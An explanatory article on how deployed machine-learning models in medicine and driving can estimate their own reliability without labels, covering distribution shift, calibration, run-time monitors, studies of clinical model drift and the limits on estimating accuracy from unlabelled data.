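# How deployed AI models can judge their own reliability, and why medicine and driving need them to

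## What does it mean for a model to assess itself?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. In this field, self-assessment means that a model in use estimates how reliable its own outputs are without access to the correct answers. The estimate matters most where correct answers come late or never and mistakes can injure people, as in medicine and driving.

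Suppose a hospital in Barcelona starts using a model that diagnoses skin lesions from close-up photographs, and that its developers trained it on images from Vienna. For each photograph, the model outputs a diagnosis and a probability. A biopsy could show whether the diagnosis is right, but the result takes days, and doctors may never do one if the output is "harmless mole". *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for small medical-imaging networks, measured the effect of such a move using archived images from the two cities. Accuracy fell from 81.7% on the Vienna images to 65.2% on the Barcelona ones. The share of melanomas that the model caught, already poor at 45.2%, fell to 18.6%.

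When a car heads west late in the afternoon, low sun can bleach part of the camera image. If the software that finds road users misses a pedestrian there, it returns the same list as it would for an empty road. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) names over-exposed images among the inputs that confound a camera-guided robot. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls a missed road user a silent failure, because the software that plans the car's path receives no sign that anything is missing.

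Both systems lack the ground truth, or label, which is the correct answer for a case, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the true position of a pedestrian. Developers have labels for the data they use to build and test a model. After deployment, labels for live cases arrive only after a delay (the label lag) or not at all.

### How the cases can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases developers used to build and test a model and the cases it is later used on. If X is the input and Y is the label, a population of cases has a joint probability P(X, Y). *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, a study of hospital records, defines a shift as a change in this joint probability between sites or over time. The joint probability can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in one factor while the other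 stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes recorded coughs as input. When the model is released as a phone app, people record coughs on their own phones, and the recordings no longer resemble the training data. A car's model might encounter more glare, fog or darkness than its training images contained.

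In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. A specialist clinic sees more melanomas than a general practice, but melanomas look the same in both. A car that moves from a suburb to a university town encounters many more cyclists, but they look the same as cyclists in the suburb.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given an input X. Suppose a medical society revises its criteria for a disease, so that a scan that didn't count as a case last year now does. Or suppose a country lowers its default speed limit in towns from 50 to 30, so that the same sign at the edge of town now means a limit of 30. If nothing else changes, the shift can't be detected from the inputs alone.

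These categories are idealisations, and a real move between hospitals rarely fits any such scheme. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories instead of three. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports that image collections differ by institution, camera, disease prevalence, referral threshold and method of confirming the diagnosis, so several factors can change at once. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) similarly criticises much of the methods literature for assuming one specific shift that real medical data do not follow.

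### Scores, and how to grade them

Most models attach a confidence score to each output, a number meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. In a classifier, the score is usually the highest probability the model assigns to any possible answer. An object detector scores each object it reports, so a pedestrian it misses may have no score at all.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the cases given 80%, about 80% turn out so.

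Other measures describe how well a model separates one kind of case from another. For a model that detects pneumonia, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of people with pneumonia whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. Precision is the share of flagged people who have it. These three measures depend on the score above which the model flags someone, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers call this ability to rank cases "discrimination".

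A second experiment in *NeuroPlast* shows why one number is not enough to assess a model. The team ran a chest X-ray model built on images of children in Guangzhou on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. AUROC was still 0.949 and sensitivity 99.4%, but specificity was only 59.4%, so the model wrongly flagged about four in ten healthy people as having pneumonia. It still ranked the cases well, but its threshold was wrong for the new population. Precision also depends on how common the disease is, so a change in prevalence (label shift) can lower it even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At the sensitivity and specificity measured here, about 71% of the model's flags are right if half of the patients have pneumonia, but only about 11% are if one in twenty has it.

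Calibration can also fail when discrimination remains good. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) built a four-way skin-lesion classifier mainly on dermoscopy images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and then ran it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is averaged over the diagnoses, fell from about 74% to 55%. Calibration also got worse, but AUROC held up comparatively well. A good AUROC at a new site is therefore weak evidence that predictions made with 80% confidence are still right about 80% of the time there.

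The same measures apply to a monitor, the component that computes a reliability signal and raises an alarm, except that the target is the model's own mistakes instead of a disease. A monitor's sensitivity is the share of the model's errors that set off an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real errors. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 can be paired with a model whose AUROC is 0.95, because the two figures measure different things.

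### Three questions that get mixed up

"Is the model reliable right now?" can mean at least three things:

1. Is this prediction right? (the per-case question)
2. How accurate is the model on this month's cases? (the batch question)
3. Are present conditions within the model's competence? (the conditions question)

These questions inform different decisions. The per-case question helps decide when to abstain, which means withholding a prediction or passing the case to a human. A hospital faces the batch question when it decides whether to keep a model in service. Answering that question without labels is called label-free performance estimation. In driving, the conditions question concerns the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. When a car leaves that domain, it needs a fallback, such as alerting the driver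 or stopping.

Measuring how often a model is right is a separate task from finding which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 900 of this month's 1,000 lesions. Its 90% accuracy doesn't show which 100 diagnoses are wrong. A score that ranks most of the wrong cases near the bottom is very useful for choosing which images a dermatologist should look at again, but it doesn't show whether there are 100 wrong cases or 300.

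If every per-case score were a calibrated probability of being correct, the average score would equal the expected accuracy for the batch. But calibration also got worse when Shakir and colleagues changed the camera, and a model cannot directly measure how much its calibration has worsened. *The Verification Tax* (2026) tested this on three language models using the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models' confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but carried no information about how far off the confidence itself was.

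People confuse the conditions question with the per-case question even more often, because so much research is about detecting out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the training data. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a safety monitor, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and models also make mistakes on familiar ones. They cite a top accuracy of close to 91% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which means roughly nine mistakes in every hundred test images even when those images come from the same source as the training images.

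A model can also work well at a hospital that played no part in its development. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes a model developed on 6,000 images from two emergency centres and then tested at a third hospital, where it was right on 96 of 100 images. The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 99%, but it was large enough to show that the model still worked there. If a monitor had raised an alarm for every patient at that hospital, nearly all of its alarms would have been false.

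### Evidence from inside and from outside

Intrinsic self-assessment is an estimate of a model's reliability made while the model is in use, without labels, from its own inputs, outputs and activations (the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output). An external check is evidence from outside the model, such as a second sensor, a human reviewer or an audit against labels. For example, software that notices a washed-out camera image is doing intrinsic self-assessment, but it can establish at most that the image is bad. A second sensor, such as radar, can detect a pedestrian that the image doesn't show.

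Some monitors are close to the boundary between intrinsic and external. Yatbaz and colleagues leave an object detector unchanged and train a small auxiliary network to predict from its activations whether the detector has missed something. The auxiliary network is a separate program and was trained with ground truth, but on the road it uses only the activations, so it is intrinsic by the source-of-information test. Ferreira and colleagues class such a monitor as external because engineers can build it independently of the model.

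The failure predictor on Daftry and colleagues' drone is a stranger case, because it uses no information from inside the system it assesses. The drone steered through forest using a single camera. On data-collection flights, the team added a stereo camera pair, treated its depth measurements as ground truth, and recorded how often the single-camera system wrongly classified flight paths as clear or blocked. They then trained a network to predict those failures from the images alone. The stereo pair provided an external check during training, but in flight the predictor had only the model's own input, so its assessment is also intrinsic.

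An ensemble is a group of models that process the same input, and disagreement among them is taken as a sign of uncertainty. If the models share a design and training data, it makes sense to treat the group as one larger model and its disagreement as intrinsic. This method can miss errors because similar models can give the same wrong answer.

A second model, trained separately on other data, brings in outside information, so it is best counted as an external check. It is a weak one because it sees the same bleached image. *The Verification Tax* also proves that a judge model with only another model's inputs and outputs cannot, in the worst case, determine that model's calibration error, however capable the judge is. How much a second model adds depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first model's, which nobody can establish without labels.

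Driving researchers call this field introspection, self-assessment, integrity monitoring or run-time monitoring, according to Yatbaz and colleagues.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were building machines that check themselves long before neural networks were in common use. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covered a range of statistical methods for catching abrupt failures. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, put the common principle in one word, redundancy. Their simplest example is a machine with a speed sensor and an acceleration sensor. Over a short interval T, the new speed should equal the old speed plus T times the acceleration, so the quantity

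r = v(now) − v(before) − T·a(before)

should stay near zero. If it does not, something is wrong with a sensor, and nobody needs to know the true speed to find that out.

The best-known example of self-assessment is in satellite navigation. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to compute a position in three dimensions. With a fifth it can test whether all the signals agree, and with a sixth it can identify a faulty signal and drop it. The FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring and says it is needed because up to two hours can pass before ground control detects and corrects a bad satellite signal. An altimeter can replace the fifth satellite, but the check then relies partly on an instrument outside the receiver. The receiver gives one warning when the signals disagree and another when there are too few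 satellites to check, so a pilot can tell a missing check from a passed one.

Roboticists took up the idea in the 2000s. In *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, Morris (2007) gave robots that explored mines and tunnels a model of their own operating state. Later groups applied introspection to perception. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) repeats the definition early work settled on, that a perception algorithm is introspective if it can predict errors in its output from the robot's current state. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes how attention was by then moving from checks at design time to monitoring in use.

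A GPS receiver can check its signals against each other because geometry determines how five accurate ones must fit together. No comparable equation links a photograph of a mole to its diagnosis, so a learned monitor for a neural network has to rely on patterns in the network's past errors. Those patterns can change when conditions do.

With language models, the term has taken on a more literal sense, because a user can ask the model how confident it is. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, describe such stated confidence as inconsistent and over-optimistic. They also asked 12 models for ratings on six other scales borrowed from psychology, across 38 tasks. In most settings, ratings of effort and ability predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence did.

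## Why is testing before release not enough?

Before release, developers run a model on labelled cases and measure how often it is right. The result holds for those cases. The argument for checking reliability during use is that the result may not hold for later cases, and that nobody will find out in time. It has four premises:

1. Conditions in use differ from conditions in testing.
2. A failing model goes on producing output that looks normal.
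3. Labels for live cases arrive late, never arrive, or change because of what the model predicted.
4. Someone has to act on the output before the label arrives.

Whoever acts on a model's output needs some signal of its reliability at the time of use. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes in how a hospital acquires its images can make a medical imaging model "fail silently", and that the hospital then needs prompt feedback that doesn't depend on ground truth.

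All four premises are claims about how deployed systems behave, so evidence can count for or against them.

### Four systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The developers did not change the models, input definitions or decision thresholds during that time, so any change in performance had to come from the systems' surroundings. Together the systems made about 1.8 million predictions. Kopanitsa compared the validation before release, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

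The study reports AUROC, which measures ranking, and the calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. To compute the slope, a statistician fits the line

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the predicted risk and q is the frequency of the event among patients with that prediction. The slope is b, and its target is 1. As Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain, a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so high risks are overstated and low risks understated. Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.71. Of the patients given a 90% risk, about 83% have the event, and of those given 5%, about 11% do. AUROC doesn't register this error, because stretching all the risks apart leaves their order the same.

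| System | What it predicts | Typical label lag | AUROC before release, in months 0–5, later | Calibration slope before release, in months 0–5, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis within 6–12 hours | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
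| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In System A, AUROC barely changed in the first six months, and its confidence intervals before and after release overlap. By then, the calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88, well outside its earlier range. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen little wrong.

This kind of miscalibration changes who gets treated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

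Kopanitsa writes in the discussion that calibration consistently failed before ranking did, but this overstates the case for System D. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope deteriorated least. A hospital that monitored only the slope would have been slow to notice the decline in ranking.

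Kopanitsa also tracked operational data, including the share of input fields that were empty when the model ran and how late the data arrived. In Systems A and B, the growing gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing. On a scale that makes the indicators comparable, the association with calibration in System A was −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for data delays and only −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. The gaps and delays grew before or while calibration declined, and the hospital could observe them as soon as the model ran.

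The early warnings in this study were missing inputs and late data. They did not depend on the model's confidence, so a program that counts empty fields could have raised them without access to the model.

The study is retrospective, has one author and covers one organisation. Because it doesn't name the systems, outsiders can't check the results against other hospitals that use the same products. Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the declines as universal. The study also excluded systems that developers retrained or adjusted, so it shows what happens to models that nobody maintains.

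The evidence for early warning is weaker than the evidence for decline. Each system has only 18 to 24 monthly data points, and two quantities that both drift in one direction will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The pooled analysis includes a term for time, and its result held when any one of the four systems was left out, but these are still associations. Kopanitsa doesn't report how many false alarms a hospital would have had if it had used them as warnings.

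### Do models always get worse?

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) wrote *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* on behalf of five radiology societies. They tell hospitals to expect a locked model, one that doesn't change after release, to perform worse as equipment, protocols and patients change.

The evidence that models get worse over time is mixed. Kopanitsa cites a German study as evidence that they can lose both calibration and discrimination, but the study supports only the claim about calibration. In that study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two hospitals and ran them on records from later years, up to 2021. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, showed no significant change between years,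 even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The team also used decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at a chosen risk threshold, and found no loss of clinical benefit. The study is limited because it tested the models on old records rather than in live use, and because the team included staff of Dedalus HealthCare, a health-software company.

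*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found similar stability in Hong Kong. A mortality model trained only on admissions from 2008 still had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for the best training year. Calibration can still worsen. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model kept an AUROC of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but its calibration slope was only 0.58.

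Vela and colleagues studied 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields and found degradation in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that this is not the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and describes decline over time as a risk that some models will escape.

The first premise is therefore false if it means that every model gets worse. But the argument requires only that some models get worse, and that testing before release doesn't reveal which ones or when.

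Repeating the test on the same cases doesn't help much, because an unchanged model normally gives the same answers to the same images, however much the patients have changed. It can catch a faulty installation or a software update that changed the results, and Brady and colleagues list it among the possible monitoring methods. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes a related point about automated judges that grade the output of clinical AI. Fixed cases can reveal that a judge's behaviour has changed, but only fresh cases reviewed by clinicians can show whether it is reliable on current patients.

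### Failures that look like success

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) divides the algorithms' failures into two kinds. In a technical failure, the program runs out of memory or lacks a software component and produces nothing. Automated alerts can catch this. In an algorithmic failure, the program finishes normally but returns something useless, such as an outline around the wrong part of the image. The logs record a success, so a person has to notice the mistake.

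A wrong risk score is harder to notice than a wrong outline. A radiologist can see that an outline is in the wrong place, but a patient whose risk is scored at 30% when it should be 20% looks like any other patient scored at 30%. No single outcome can show that the score was wrong, so people can find the error only by comparing many predictions with many outcomes.

### Waiting for the answer

That comparison needs labels. Kopanitsa's System C made 96,000 predictions over 18 to 24 months, or roughly 130 to 175 a day. With a lag of two to eight weeks, about 1,800 to 9,800 predictions lack labels at any time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. About 14.5% of System C's cases have the diagnosis, so collecting 200 of them takes eight to eleven days on top of the lag.

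Some predictions can't be checked because the true outcome is never known. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied models that predict whether comatose patients will recover after cardiac arrest. For 1,650 of 2,676 patients, doctors had withdrawn life support, and nobody can know whether those patients would otherwise have woken up. The researchers tried ten ways of dealing with the missing outcomes, some based on past decisions and some on estimates from a panel of 38 experts. The resulting models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. Yet for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. Testing on patients with known outcomes, before or after release, can't show which model is right about the others.

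Labels can also mislead when they arrive. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a correct warning can look like a false alarm if it prompts treatment that prevents the event. This may partly explain why the calibration slope in Kopanitsa's study fell most in Systems A and B, whose warnings go to ward staff. The study did not model this effect.

The fourth premise, that the decision cannot wait, holds most firmly for forecasts. System A predicts what will happen in the next 24 hours, so the prediction is no longer useful once the label exists. Driving decisions can't wait at all, because a car moving at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Diagnosis allows more time, since a doctor can sometimes delay treatment until a biopsy result comes back.

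The hospital's decision about whether to keep a system in service is less urgent than the decision about one patient, although mistakes accumulate while the hospital waits. Kopanitsa's monthly figures are relevant to the hospital's decision, but a ward team can't use them to work out which patient's score to distrust that day.

### Does the signal have to come from the model?

The four premises don't establish where the signal should come from. Concluding that a model needs intrinsic self-assessment requires a fifth premise, that no external check can supply the signal in time.

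In radiology that premise is often false. Brady and colleagues note that almost all approved tools assist a radiologist, who typically catches a mistake about a particular patient before the report is final. The radiologist is therefore a fast external check. The premise is much more plausible for a system that works without supervision, because checking accuracy after the fact leaves a period when the system gives wrong results and nobody has enough data to know. For such systems, Brady and colleagues suggest testing whether each input resembles the training data, which is an intrinsic check, or comparing the output with other models' outputs, which is an external one.

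Kopanitsa's study supports monitoring the flow of data into a model, but its warning signs leave open whether a model can judge its own reliability. Although missing inputs count as intrinsic evidence, detecting them is very different from a model estimating its own accuracy. Timestamps in the hospital's information systems, not the model, reveal data delays.

### Objections

Even where an intrinsic signal is available, an external check may do better. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to treat monitoring as a formal hypothesis test. The hospital first chooses the largest drop in performance it will tolerate, τ. It then assumes that

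performance before release − performance now ≤ τ

and raises an alarm only if the new data are strong enough to reject this assumption. The hospital can set the rate of false alarms in advance, which is a real advantage over a confidence score whose own reliability may have slipped. The weakness is that measuring current performance takes labels, and Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels among the unsolved problems.

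A common reply is that hospitals seldom monitor AI tools after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical regulator, had a plan for surveillance after release. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring as often manual and reactive. An informatics chief interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". Little has been published about monitoring, either. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases and found 18 studies that met their criteria, only some of which monitored a system in live use.

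If hospitals neglect external checks, the obvious remedy is to do them, and a hospital with nobody to review outcomes may have nobody to respond to a model's alarm either. A stronger argument for models that judge their own reliability is that labelled audits come after the fact and human reviewers can be misled by the software. Brady and colleagues cite an experiment in which even the most experienced readers of mammograms did significantly worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category.

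Another objection is that the user can simply narrow the conditions in which the model runs, without needing a confidence score. The Mayo Clinic did this with a program that outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain. Technical failures rose through much of 2024. When the program failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to the large images and thin slices that new CT scanners often produced. The team stopped sending the program images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began work on a new model.

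These failures were crashes, which are easy to count, but finding the pattern still took an annual review of many cases. If the program had instead returned plausible but wrong outlines, the failure log would have stayed empty. The new rule is itself a check at the time of use, because it reads the properties of each scan and rejects some scans. It answers the conditions question for a limit that people have already discovered, but doesn't protect against unknown ones.

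Better models might also reduce the need for monitoring, because good training can prevent some of the failures that a monitor would otherwise have to catch. The German models give some support to this. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues included records with some of the information removed in the training data, so that the models would cope with incomplete data. Their earlier work had found that this improved AUROC a day after admission by around 4%. Missing data also accompanied declining calibration in Kopanitsa's systems.

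It is unlikely to remove them all, since calibration still shifted for two of the three German conditions. Accuracy also changes how people behave. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists may stop checking an AI system that is usually right, so its few remaining mistakes would be more likely to get through.

The most serious objection is that needing models to judge their own reliability doesn't show that they can. If no signal available at the time of use is good enough, the hospital should keep a person in charge of each decision, restrict the model to cases where the correct answers come quickly, or not use it. Which of these applies depends on how much anyone can learn about a model's accuracy without correct answers, and concept shift is one limit on that.

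## Can accuracy be known without correct answers?

Unlabelled cases alone don't determine how accurate a model is on them. Estimating accuracy requires an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and different assumptions can produce very different estimates from the same data, even for a test with only two possible results.

### Two hospitals

Suppose a hospital uses a blood test for a disease and treats a positive result as the diagnosis. The test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of the hospital's patients are ill. Of every 1,000 patients, the test correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 150, so it flags 60% of them. It also correctly clears 350, so its accuracy is 80%.

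A second hospital adopts the test and finds that it flags only 36% of patients. Nobody there has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

If this is covariate shift, a result means the same as it did before. At the first hospital, 75% of flagged patients were ill and 87.5% of cleared patients were healthy, so accuracy at the second is

0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.83.

If it is label shift, ill and healthy people test as they did before, but the share of ill people, π, has changed. The test then flags a share 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) of patients, which equals 0.36 only if π is 0.1. Accuracy is

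0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72.

| Per 1,000 patients at the second hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 360 |
| Ill | 350 | 100 |
| Flagged and ill | 270 | 90 |
| Cleared but ill | 80 | 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 72% |

The hospital can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell from 80%. Under one explanation most of the flagged patients need treatment, and under the other most of them don't. Testing a million more patients wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict 36% and more tests would only measure that figure more precisely.

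Under concept shift, the test's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It is 100% if every flagged patient is ill and every cleared patient is healthy, and 0% if the reverse is true. The test flags 36% of patients in either case.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a type of shift. The test flags 30% of healthy people and 90% of ill people, so any mixture of the two groups must have a flag rate between 30% and 90%. A hospital that saw a rate of 20% in a large sample could therefore reject pure label shift. It could never reject covariate shift this way, because covariate shift is compatible with any flag rate.

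### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the problem is general. They assumed far more knowledge than any hospital has: the full joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs and correct answers for the old cases (the source), and the exact mix of inputs P(X) for the new ones (the target). They showed (Proposition 1) that, without further assumptions, this knowledge determines accuracy on the target if and only if it leaves exactly one possibility for the target's P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input.

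If only one P(Y|X) is possible, anyone can combine it with the known inputs to calculate how often a given model is wrong.

For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, A and B, both fit everything known but disagree about some inputs that really occur. We can build a classifier that answers "healthy" where A gives illness a higher probability than B does, and "ill" where A gives it a lower one. On every input where the candidates disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under A than under B, so its total error is higher under A by the sum of |A(x) − B(x)| · P(x) over those inputs. Since both candidates fit the data equally well, we can't tell from the data which error is the real one.

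So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In the hospital example, the correct estimate is 83% under covariate shift and 72% under label shift, so a method that gives either figure is wrong under the other kind of shift.

The result applies in full to intrinsic self-assessment. A fixed neural network computes its activations and confidence scores from the input, so they add no information about the new labels beyond what the inputs and the source data already contain. A monitor built on records from a hundred other hospitals does have extra information about how labels tend to change from place to place, but using it means assuming that the new hospital resembles those hundred.

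The proof relies on a chosen classifier, so the problem may not arise for a particular model. For example, a test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, from a hospital where half the patients are ill, will be 80% accurate at the second hospital under either covariate shift or label shift. Garg and colleagues overlook such cases in their illustration, which uses two overlapping bell curves. They write that the two kinds of shift imply different errors for every classifier, but their derivation has a sign error. If the two groups are equally common in the source, a cut-off halfway between them has the same error under both kinds of shift. Proposition 1 doesn't depend on the illustration.

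Later work on other tasks faces the same limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for models that output a list of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a stated probability. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, take the limit as given for radar, where background echoes change and nobody can promptly check what was there.

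### Importance weighting

If the kind of shift is known, accuracy can be recovered by importance weighting. The idea is to reuse the old labelled cases but count each one more or less heavily, so that the weighted collection resembles the new population. Under covariate shift, the error on the new cases equals the average over the old cases of

w(x) · (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

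Flagged patients made up 60% of patients at the first hospital and make up 36% at the second, so each flagged patient gets a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. Each cleared patient gets a weight of 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. The 450 correct flags count as 270 and the 350 correct clearances as 560, which gives 830 correct out of 1,000.

Under label shift, the weights are P_new(y) / P_old(y) instead. Each ill patient gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each healthy patient gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The 450 correct flags then count as 90 and the 350 correct clearances as 630, for a total of 720.

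The second calculation needs the new prevalence, which the hospital has to work out from the flag rate. With several diagnoses, the single equation becomes a set of equations based on the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes inverting this matrix to estimate the label frequencies, and an alternative that re-estimates them repeatedly until they settle.

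Either way, a weak model makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. For the blood test, π = (flag rate − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in prevalence. For a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the same error becomes five points. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) uses the term "weak identification" for the general problem, in which quite different shifts produce inputs that are hard to tell apart with the number of cases available.

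Importance weighting cannot work where new inputs lie outside the source data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a study sample with no women. No weighting of the men can show how well the model does on women, and the formula for the weight divides by zero. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the source's P(Y|X) is arbitrary for inputs the source never contains, so there is nothing to carry over to the new data.

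Having very few old cases that resemble the new ones is nearly as bad as having none. A simulation in *Mandoline* (2021) used 10,000 old and 10,000 new cases, and all the new ones had an irrelevant extra feature that very few old ones had. The weights came from a classifier trained to tell old cases from new, which put enormous weight on the few old cases with the feature. When the feature was rare enough among the old cases, the weighted estimate was worse than reusing the old figure. This is a serious problem for images, because a new camera can add such a feature to every picture it takes.

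Old labels may also be incomplete, for example because doctors only biopsy moles that look suspicious. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows that a model's error on a new population is still identifiable in such cases, given covariate shift and some further assumptions about how the source labels were produced.

A wrong guess about the cause of a shift can make the estimate worse than no estimate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, and simulated two causes of a fall in recorded listening. In one, people listened less, so more of them would leave. In the other, a database fault replaced some customers' activity with zeros, but nothing about the customers had changed. Importance weighting misestimated the model's F1 score, which combines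 precision and sensitivity, by 0.01 when people listened less and by 0.16 with the fault. Assuming that performance hadn't changed would have been off by only 0.09 with the fault. A second method, which assumes that only the recording has changed, was off by 0.05 with the fault and by 0.41 when people listened less.

A hospital could make the same mistake if a laboratory feed failed and the missing results made patients look healthier. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline itself, so that engineers know which mechanism changed. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the monitoring adds information from outside the model's inputs.

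### Changed inputs and lower accuracy

Detecting that inputs have changed is much easier than finding out whether accuracy has fallen. To detect the change, the second hospital only has to notice that 36% is far from 60%. But under covariate shift, accuracy improved slightly despite this large change.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often shift detectors raise alarms about harmless changes. They studied models that make predictions for rows of a table after reading some labelled example rows. They ran 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets with known shifts, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 percentage points. In a dataset about people's incomes, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the new cases, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on essentially every batch.

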